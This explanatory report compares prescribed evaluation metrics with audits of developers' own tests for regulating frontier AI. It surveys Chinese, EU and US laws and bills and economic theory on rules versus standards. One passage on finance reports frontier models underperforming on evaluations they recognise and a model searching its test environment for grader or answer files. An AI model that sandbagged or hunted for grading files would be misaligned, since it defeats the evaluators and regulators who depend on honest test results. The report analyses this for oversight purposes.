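# Fixed metrics or audits of developers' own: how frontier AI evaluation should be regulated

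## What is the difference between fixing a metric and auditing a developer's own?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The category has no sharp boundary, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually go by the amount of computing power used in training, which a regulator can check without knowing what the model can do. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules*. A regulator can therefore use computing power to decide which developers a law covers, but not to determine how dangerous their models are.

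Developers and governments rely on safety evaluations, in which a tester gives a model tasks, records what it does and turns the record into a number or a grade. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Others measure how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, or whether it tries to escape human control. The results affect major decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that requires stronger security and tighter limits on release when a model reaches certain levels of capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. Governments could go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages regulators who decide whether a high-risk model may go on the market, and who can demand more tests, safeguards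 or training first.

A government that wants to rely on such tests can fix the metric by naming the test, specifying the scoring and perhaps setting a pass mark. Or it can let each developer choose its own tests and have an auditor or supervisor examine the choice. The two approaches differ mostly in who exercises judgment and when. Officials who fix a metric decide once, in advance, for every developer. Under an audit, the developer decides first and the auditor then reviews that decision, one company or one model at a time. Many proposals fall somewhere in between, and the debate about them often conflates several questions that have separate answers.

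### Four choices behind one score

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a hundred questions about what to do when a biology experiment goes wrong, and the model gets 62% of them right. The case is invented, but only just. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 61% for the company's model Beam on a test of this kind. A score of 31% already beats the median expert biologist, according to the biosecurity group SecureBio. Reflection nonetheless rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", the result of a comparison with other models that anyone can download. (On a test of dangerous ability a high score is the bad news, so "passing" means staying below the limit.)

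The 62% depends on someone's choice of metric, which is a defined way of turning a model's behaviour into a number or grade. Here the metric rests on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that testers run the same way on different models. Choosing a metric means choosing scoring rules as well as a subject. On the test that Beam took, a model earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no wrong one, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On a different biology task in the same report, Beam averaged 27.9% over all its attempts but scored 51.6% when only the best of three attempts at each problem counted. Both figures are valid, since the average describes a typical attempt and the higher figure is closer to what a persistent user might get.

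A threshold is separate from the metric itself. It is the value at which some action is required, such as adding a safeguard or halting release, and it need not be a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that classes a model as "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one of the developer's threat scenarios, and that promises to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk. A metric does not determine where its threshold belongs. A score of 62% sounds alarming because it is twice the expert figure, but less so given that several freely available models score about the same.

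Someone must also run the test. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a favorable result. Outsiders can run the test only if they have access to the model, and developers decide who gets access and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish between writing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting it. They see a conflict of interest for AI companies in all three jobs, and a risk of one for outside testers who depend on AI companies for their next commission. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, compared how governments and private firms share this work in nine oversight regimes from other industries. Public bodies, or private testers they appoint, tended to be more involved where the risks were high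 and the information sensitive.

Finally, someone has to judge the result and decide what happens next. Governments often leave this open. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Most provisions that call for a test specify the kind of test but not the benchmark, the threshold or what failure means. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but of these, only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

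### Five arrangements

The table sets out five regimes that result from different answers to these questions. It shows each in its typical form, but in practice who runs the test can vary.

| Arrangement | Picks the metric | Sets the threshold | Runs the test | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed pass mark | Regulator | Regulator | Developer or a tester the regulator names | Regulator, almost mechanically |
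| Mandatory reporting | Regulator | Developer | Developer | Developer, in public view |
| Open principle | Developer | Developer | Developer | Regulator |
| Compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Developer | Auditor, against the developer's own framework |
| Approved assessor | Assessor, with government approval | Assessor, with government approval | Assessor | Assessor, who reports to government |

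With a prescribed pass mark, the regulator announces that no model scoring 60% or more on the biology test may go on sale without extra safeguards. The regulator need not write the test itself. SecureBio, for example, belongs to a consortium that will supply the European Commission with ready-made biological evaluations. At 62%, the invented model is over the limit, and the developer has little to argue about. But on a fresh set of a hundred similar questions, a model of exactly this ability would score below 60% by chance roughly three times in ten. The limit may also be in the wrong place. If a regulator had set it at the expert level of 31%, all thirteen models in Reflection's comparison would have failed, since the weakest scored 48.3%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has described the science as too immature for independent evaluations to certify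 that a system is safe, and a pass mark comes close to being such a certificate.

A hard limit also encourages gaming, or improving the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. If refusals count as wrong answers, a developer can lower a model's score from 62% to 59% by training it to decline a few more questions. The knowledge stays in the model, and a determined user may still be able to extract it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this tactic among the ways a company could make a model look weaker than it is, along with making little effort to draw out dangerous abilities and giving outside testers an inferior version.

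Under mandatory reporting, the regulator keeps the prescribed test but drops the pass mark. The developer must publish the 62%, and anyone can compare it with a rival's score. The developer then explains that its own threshold is 75%. Most readers will be unable to tell whether it had good reasons for that figure or chose it after seeing the score, and the score alone will not help them much. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* concedes that helpfulness in a practical science is hard to measure. Reflection also ran a trial in which ten people without a scientific education used Beam for five hours on a written planning exercise, and the expert grader gave nine of them zero. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but the result shows that a model can score highly on a test and still give a novice little practical help.

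A law can name no test and require only that developers evaluate their models by "state of the art" methods. The developer then submits its 62% with an argument for it, and the regulator has to judge whether the test was a good choice, whether the developer tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, and whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that knows this much. This approach allows better evidence than any single benchmark provides. It also lets a developer pick an easy test, and if a competitor reports 40% on some other test, nobody can say which model is more dangerous. Reviewing even candid choices takes expertise. Reflection openly reports that it ran only 107 of the 279 questions in a virology test because the rest require images, and a regulator would have to work out how much the missing questions matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals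 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, so the regulator would often be choosing between imperfect answers.

A compliance audit starts from the developer's frontier AI framework, its written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Suppose the developer commits in its framework to run the biology test before each release and to halt if the score reaches 70%. The auditor confirms that the test took place, that the score was 62% and that this is below 70%, then signs the report. The auditor does not have to examine how the developer chose 70%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, makes the same distinction in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) between confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's own work, and robustness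 assessments, which apply independent methods.

Reflection, for example, asked how much risk Beam adds to a world that already contains similar models, and concluded that it adds very little. An auditor could verify every number in that argument without considering whether other companies' models are the right baseline. That would take an adequacy assessment, an outside judgment on whether the framework and its metrics are good enough. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, provides for annual compliance audits for large developers, and adequacy assessments for the very largest.

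The bill gives the adequacy assessments to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses to examine AI developers or models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* a market in which government sets the outcomes and competing IVOs check whether AI systems meet them. To get a licence under the House bill, an IVO would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, and a Commerce Department official would have to find them adequate. An IVO could set the 62% aside, run a trial with volunteers and try to break the model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom to define metrics, rather than merely validate those a company has selected.

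The value of this freedom depends on the assessor's independence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. If one IVO accepts 62% and another does not, the developer will probably hire the first. This is a route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator or auditor is steered towards the interests of the firms it oversees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also warns of proposed requirements that rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

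### Rules and principles

Part of this difference matches an older legal distinction between rules and principles. A rule is specific enough that checking compliance takes little judgment, while a principle states an aim and takes judgment to apply. In Schuett and colleagues' driving example, a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. They treat the two as ends of a scale. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is at the principle end. A duty to evaluate every model for dangerous capabilities before release is more specific, and a duty to do so by a named protocol is more specific still.

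The prescribed pass mark is near the rule end of the scale, and the open principle is near the other end. The compliance audit is harder to place because the auditor applies something close to a rule (halt at 70%), but the developer wrote it under a loose legal duty to have a framework. With an approved assessor, government states the aim and a private body turns it into tests. How specific a requirement should be and who should specify it are therefore separate questions, and a regime can get one right but not the other.

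### The comparison with accounting and banking

Financial regulators have faced both questions for decades. A company knows its own accounts better than any outsider and has reasons to make them look good. Accounting authorities have tried detailed rules and broad principles, and auditors have checked the results under each. Banking supervisors have let large banks calculate their required capital with internal models, the banks' own statistical models of their risk, and have also imposed their own formulas and tests. An AI developer is in much the same position because it holds most of the information and profits from a reassuring number. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) already translates six mechanisms of Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, into proposals for frontier AI.

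Two differences limit the comparison with finance. First, financial losses eventually come to light, while frontier AI regulation aims to prevent events that should never happen even once. If a bank's model predicts that losses will exceed a certain sum on one trading day in a hundred, a year of trading should bring two or three such days, and ten would show that the model is wrong. The US House of Representatives bill, by contrast, defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If the 62% model goes on sale and no disaster follows, the threshold may have been sound, or everyone may have been lucky. Second, AI models change too fast for a longer record to help much. Mehta would track AI over weeks to a few quarters, whereas banking works with cycles of several years. Finance itself also handled rare events badly.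 *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) cites the Bank of England's finding that, before 2008, banks trusted complex models that failed to account for extreme, low-probability outcomes. Evidence from finance is therefore a better guide to how firms report and how auditors check than to whether anyone can quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

Unlike a loan, an AI model can also behave differently when it is examined. Mehta cites experiments showing that frontier models can underperform on evaluations they recognise, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Reflection AI found that during one biology task, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, though it found nothing useful. The company also counts how often Beam remarks that it is in a test, and cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. So the 62% could understate what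 the invented model can do even if the developer, the tester and the auditor have all been honest.

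## What do existing AI laws and bills require?

Among the main regimes, only China's requires AI developers to reach set scores, and its tests mostly cover what a chatbot may say. The European Union and the US states that regulate frontier models let developers choose their own tests and thresholds. They differ in who reviews those choices and what the reviewer can do about a bad one. Several US federal bills would assign this review to government-licensed assessors, and one draft would have the government set safety standards itself.

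### China's pass rates

Since August 2023, a Chinese regulation has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, if their service could sway public opinion. The pass marks are in a separate technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued in February 2024. Under this document, a company must build three banks of test questions, draw a random sample from each and meet a pass rate. Its training data must also pass.

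| Subject of the test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

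The limit on refusals stops a company from passing simply by having its model decline anything sensitive. The questions that the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious company would be most tempted to block entirely.

By the definition used here, China has a fixed metric but no fixed benchmark. The document sets the subjects, sample sizes and pass rates, but each company writes its own questions and may carry out the assessment itself. If one company reports 93% and another 97%, the second may have a safer model, or it may just have written easier questions.

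The question bank must cover 31 risks, few of which relate to catastrophe. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting the overthrow of the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. TC260-003 also tells companies to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons, but it attaches no test or number to any of these.

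The pass marks would not transfer well to such dangers. A service can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 risky questions and still pass. A government may be able to tolerate that many insults or political errors, but even one set of usable instructions for a biological weapon could be unacceptable.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003 on 1 November 2025 and kept its use of question banks and pass rates. The "T" in its name marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. In practice, companies give it more weight than a recommendation because they need the regulator's acceptance to launch a service, and the standard shows what an acceptable assessment looks like.

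### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU's AI Act uses a numerical threshold to help determine which frontier models face its strictest duties. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may change that figure and add benchmarks as the technology develops. A benchmark adopted under Article 51 would determine only whether a model belongs in this category, not whether it is safe enough to sell.

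Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article is an open principle because it names no protocol and sets no pass mark, but the word "standardised" leaves room for firmer requirements. If European standards bodies write a harmonised standard for this work, a developer that follows it will be legally presumed to comply. Europe could therefore move a long way towards fixed metrics without amending the Act.

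Until such a standard exists, developers can rely on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show by other means that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

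The chapter defines "state of the art" as the forefront of current research and practice, so doing what most competitors do may not be enough. Evaluations must measure what they are supposed to measure, and their results must hold outside the test environment and be reproducible by others. Testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic wrongdoer would, and must guard against models that deliberately underperform. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

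These requirements govern the quality of a test but don't specify which test to use. The developer of the hypothetical model that scored 62% on a biology test would have to report more than the score. It would also have to explain why the test captures the risk and show that a more determined tester would not have got 80%.

Developers also set the thresholds, which the code calls systemic risk tiers, and define them for each risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer therefore has to describe a more dangerous level of capability before the next model exists. It then explains why risks below a given tier are acceptable and leaves a safety margin for error. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer may use and justify another criterion.

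The code is firmer about which risks developers must examine. Every signatory must cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on what it knows about its own model and similar ones. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. If they do, the developer must decide whether the behaviour is a systemic risk and, if so, devise risk tiers for it.

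The signatory sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on it. It can demand documents and further information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can then require a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

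When the Commission uses these powers to evaluate a model, it has to choose its own tests rather than only judge other people's metrics. SecureBio's consortium will supply some of those tests. The developer picks the first metric, but the Commission can then apply a second one that the developer has not seen. Submitting an easy test is therefore riskier than the wording of Article 55 suggests, but developers also have less certainty than a published pass mark would give them.

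### US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, to write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so the company chooses both the threshold and the metric used to set it. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

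*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose enough information for the state to check on them and for later laws to build on. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

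The law does less to "verify" than to "trust", since it doesn't require an outside auditor to examine the framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, but it is hard to punish a company that follows a weak one. Singer and colleagues identify the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that California still has to make. That choice matters a great deal because the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce if a company promises only to "assess biological risks appropriately".

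SB 53 does not prescribe a common test, so readers cannot rank the results that companies publish.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The original text set a limit on release, expressed as a principle: developers could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that limit, but developers must still publish a framework and follow it. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

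Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law adds an annual outside audit, which brings Illinois closer to the compliance audit than California or New York are. The developer still writes the framework that sets its thresholds.

Under SB 813, California will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI companies. The governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026). The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate IVOs. An applicant must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether the applicant is competent to identify metrics, has enough technical staff and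 can stay independent of the companies it assesses.

California thus plans to vet the people who choose the metrics and leave the choice to them. Under SB 813, developers don't have to hire an IVO to operate in California. A developer that does hire one gets a modest legal benefit, because a court hearing a claim for harm must treat an audit under the standards as relevant but not conclusive. Designated IVOs will report on their methods to the agency and the legislature each year, which may eventually show whether they are converging on the same tests. CIO Dive reported that a companion measure, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

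### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that combines a compliance audit with an approved assessor and applies them to companies of different sizes. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had earlier released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act of 2026, which also covered matters such as workforce training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

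Under the bill, any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report when it releases such a model. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a dangerous model could be trained with only 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

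A large developer must publish a framework but chooses its own thresholds, much as under SB 53. The text refers to "risk thresholds utilized by such developer". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. These requirements might stay general or gradually become detailed rules.

Once a year the large developer hires a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety but does not need a government licence, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework, describes any material departures and examines internal controls, but does not have to say whether the framework's thresholds are sensible. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

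Very large developers must have this audit and must also retain a licensed IVO to make an adequacy assessment. The IVO judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a very broad principle. To apply it literally, an assessor would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and the bill prescribes no method for doing so.

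To get a licence, an assessor (IVO) must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, its staff's qualifications, its procedure for correcting deficiencies and how it will keep its methods current. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding "every element" of the plan adequate, and can seek advice from panels of experts in particular risks. The government therefore approves the metrics but doesn't write them, and it may approve different metrics for different assessors.

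The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that the "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". An IVO that built its assessments around a biology exam would have to replace the exam once every new model could easily pass it, or lose its licence. This provision addresses a common problem with fixed metrics, that officials write them into law and then forget them. But it still depends on someone in government noticing that a test has stopped working, perhaps before the IVO is willing to admit it.

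An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a reason to report problems. But the bill protects a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so its main risk is of being penalised by the regulator.

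The IVO reports at least every six months and sends its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. If a new ability or other new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplementary report. The developer must respond to recommendations within a fixed period, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether the response is good enough. A developer that fails to hire an IVO or denies it access faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no comparable penalty for leaving a weakness uncorrected, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

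The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", at first for up to about 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Before making a formal finding, the department must apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging imminent risk and attach the result. This is the closest the bill comes to an official metric. A provisional order can be issued without that step. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so the most drastic decision it allows might rest on judgment alone.

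### Washington since September 2026

The US House of Representatives referred the original bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. Trahan has since produced a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on 4 December that Obernolte had not formally joined it, although he and Trahan were still talking. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which directly threatened the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The revised version does not override stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards.

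Two newer proposals would give government a larger role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model, with IVOs doing the assessments. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of both parties, goes further. It would require models to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. This would be the nearest American equivalent of a prescribed pass mark, although a standard need not be a single score.

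The SAFE draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make developers specify and observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Before officials could enforce such a bound, they would have to settle on a way to measure how fast a model's abilities are growing. Most of the draft's provisions would take 18 months to come into force, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. All of these bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

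The White House has moved faster, largely through agreements with companies. An executive order in June asked them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A second order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September. The vice president said the administration would prefer to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

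Hashim and colleagues report that this body has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Outside audits may therefore begin before any IVO holds a licence under federal or Californian law. Their value will depend on whether the auditors are allowed to question a company's metrics or only to confirm that it used them.

The table sets out where each regime places these decisions. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its two checks answer different questions.

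| Regime | Picks the metric | Sets the threshold | Checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Government, though companies write the questions | Government | Company or outside assessor, then the regulator | In force; formally a recommended standard |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer | Developer | European Commission | In force; Commission has enforcement powers |
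| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer | State attorney general | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | State authorities | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Outside auditor, every year | Enacted |
| California, SB 813 | IVO | None in the law | IVO, if a developer hires one | Enacted; designation rules due by January 2028 |
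| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developers | Developer | Developer | Outside auditor, every year | Bill; revised version also proposed |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developers | IVO, with government approval | IVO, applying a broad legal test | IVO, at least every six months | Bill; revised version also proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government | Government evaluators | Discussion draft |

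## When does theory favour fixed rules over judgment?

Economic theory favours a fixed rule when many similar cases recur and the rule stays accurate long enough to justify the work of writing it. Frontier AI has few developers and its models change fast, so the case for fixed metrics is weak on these grounds alone. It is stronger if a wrong decision could be catastrophic, or if the regulator cannot check developers' judgment closely.

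### What a rule costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from principles (which legal theorists call "standards") by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a principle requires afterwards, when it judges what someone did. Under a principle, companies and regulators must work out what safe conduct requires in each case.

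Rules therefore tend to cost more to write and less to apply. Suppose a rule costs *R* more to write than a principle, saves *s* in each case, and covers *n* cases before it goes out of date. The rule is cheaper if

*R* < *n* × *s*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a biology test with a pass mark costs $10 million to develop and saves the developer and regulator $1 million per model because they no longer argue about which test to use. The rule breaks even after ten models, which takes a year if five developers each release two models a year that need the test. If the rule goes out of date after six months, it covers five models and recovers only half its cost. A speed limit, by contrast, governs millions of journeys and can last for decades.

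An outdated test may not need a complete rewrite, though. If fresh questions cost $3 million every six months, each new version saves $2 million more than it costs, and the rule comes out ahead after two years.

For theory to favour a fixed rule, the cases it covers must also be alike. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that general-purpose models make AI harder to regulate because each can do so many things. Every model can take the same biology exam, but the same score means something different for a model behind its developer's filters than for one that anyone can download and alter.

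Part of the common objection to rules, that they catch harmless cases and miss dangerous ones, applies only to simple rules. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A regulator could prescribe a ten-part testing protocol in advance, and an official applying a principle could rely on a single exam score. A more detailed rule can reduce these errors, but it takes more work to write.

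So far the comparison covers only administrative costs. Let *d* be the expected harm per case that the rule prevents compared with judgment. The rule now wins if

*R* < *n* × (*s* + *d*)

If judgment let through one more billion-dollar incident per thousand models than the rule did, *d* would be $1 million, and the break-even point would fall from ten models to five. If the prescribed test missed the danger and the rule let through one more such incident per thousand models than judgment did, *d* would be negative, the saving would disappear, and no number of models would repay the cost. When incidents are this costly, making fewer serious mistakes matters much more than being cheaper to run.

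Weak enforcement usually favours fixed rules. An official can check a score against a 60% limit in minutes, but needs specialists to decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the agency has none, a principle makes the developer do little more than it chooses to. Penalties matter too. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, a theoretical model of financial reporting, allows for misreporting under both approaches, because managers have discretion under principles and can design transactions around the wording of rules. In the model, high enough penalties can lead to efficient reporting under either approach. California's maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer its law covers, whereas a European fine can reach 3%.

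### Effort follows the measure

Even a cheap and accurate test can do harm if it draws effort away from what it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model an employer whose worker has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Rewarding a measured task gets more of it done, but often takes effort away from the others. A teacher paid a bonus for exam results may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the exam does not test.

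If the employer can measure only one of two tasks, the best strength for the incentive is proportional to

*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort is lost for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour spent on a biology test is worth 1, an hour spent looking for unforeseen dangers is worth 3, and each hour on the test takes half an hour from the search. The result is 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5, so the employer should offer no reward for the test, however accurate it is. This can explain why some employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well.

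An AI developer could fall into this trap without cheating. If its biology score must stay below 60%, it may move safety staff from work on cyberattacks or loss of control to work on biology. The loss is smaller if the company can hire more people. Work on the test may also help elsewhere, as when a filter for dangerous biology questions also catches chemical ones. The result also assumes that the worker would do something useful without a reward. A pass mark can't reduce a developer's work on untested risks if it would have done none anyway.

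The argument counts against attaching large consequences to a narrow measure, whoever picks it. It doesn't clearly favour developer-chosen metrics, since a developer audited only against its own 70% threshold has the same reason to concentrate on that number as it would if a regulator had set it.

### Weak evidence cuts both ways

In 2016 the accounting researchers Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue modelled the choice between rules and an auditor's judgment. Their model, described in Chicago Booth Review's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* (2016), includes a company, an auditor, a standard setter and investors. The company's managers can improve their chances of a favourable audit by manipulating the evidence they show the auditor or by paying the auditor on the side.

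The best standard in this model lets the auditor use judgment when the evidence is strong enough and applies a fixed rule when it is weak. It should leave more to judgment when the auditor's independence is hard to compromise and when the evidence is hard to tamper with.

Frontier AI meets both conditions poorly. The developer controls much of the evidence, including how hard its staff tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and it often pays the auditor. The theory therefore seems to favour fixed rules. But AI regulators do not yet know enough to write them, because they do not know which score indicates danger. Weak evidence makes any threshold they set doubtful, as well as the developer's own judgment.

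A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty with a rule about missing evidence. For example, a developer that cannot show its model is below a dangerous level of capability would have to apply the safeguards for that level. The regulator would not have to pick a test in advance, but it would still have to judge whether the developer's evidence was good enough.

### When proxies stop working

Most rules regulate something easy to measure instead of what the government cares about. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* studies what happens when such a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. For instance, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would travel along an orbital path but strike before completing a full orbit, and the treaty did not forbid it.

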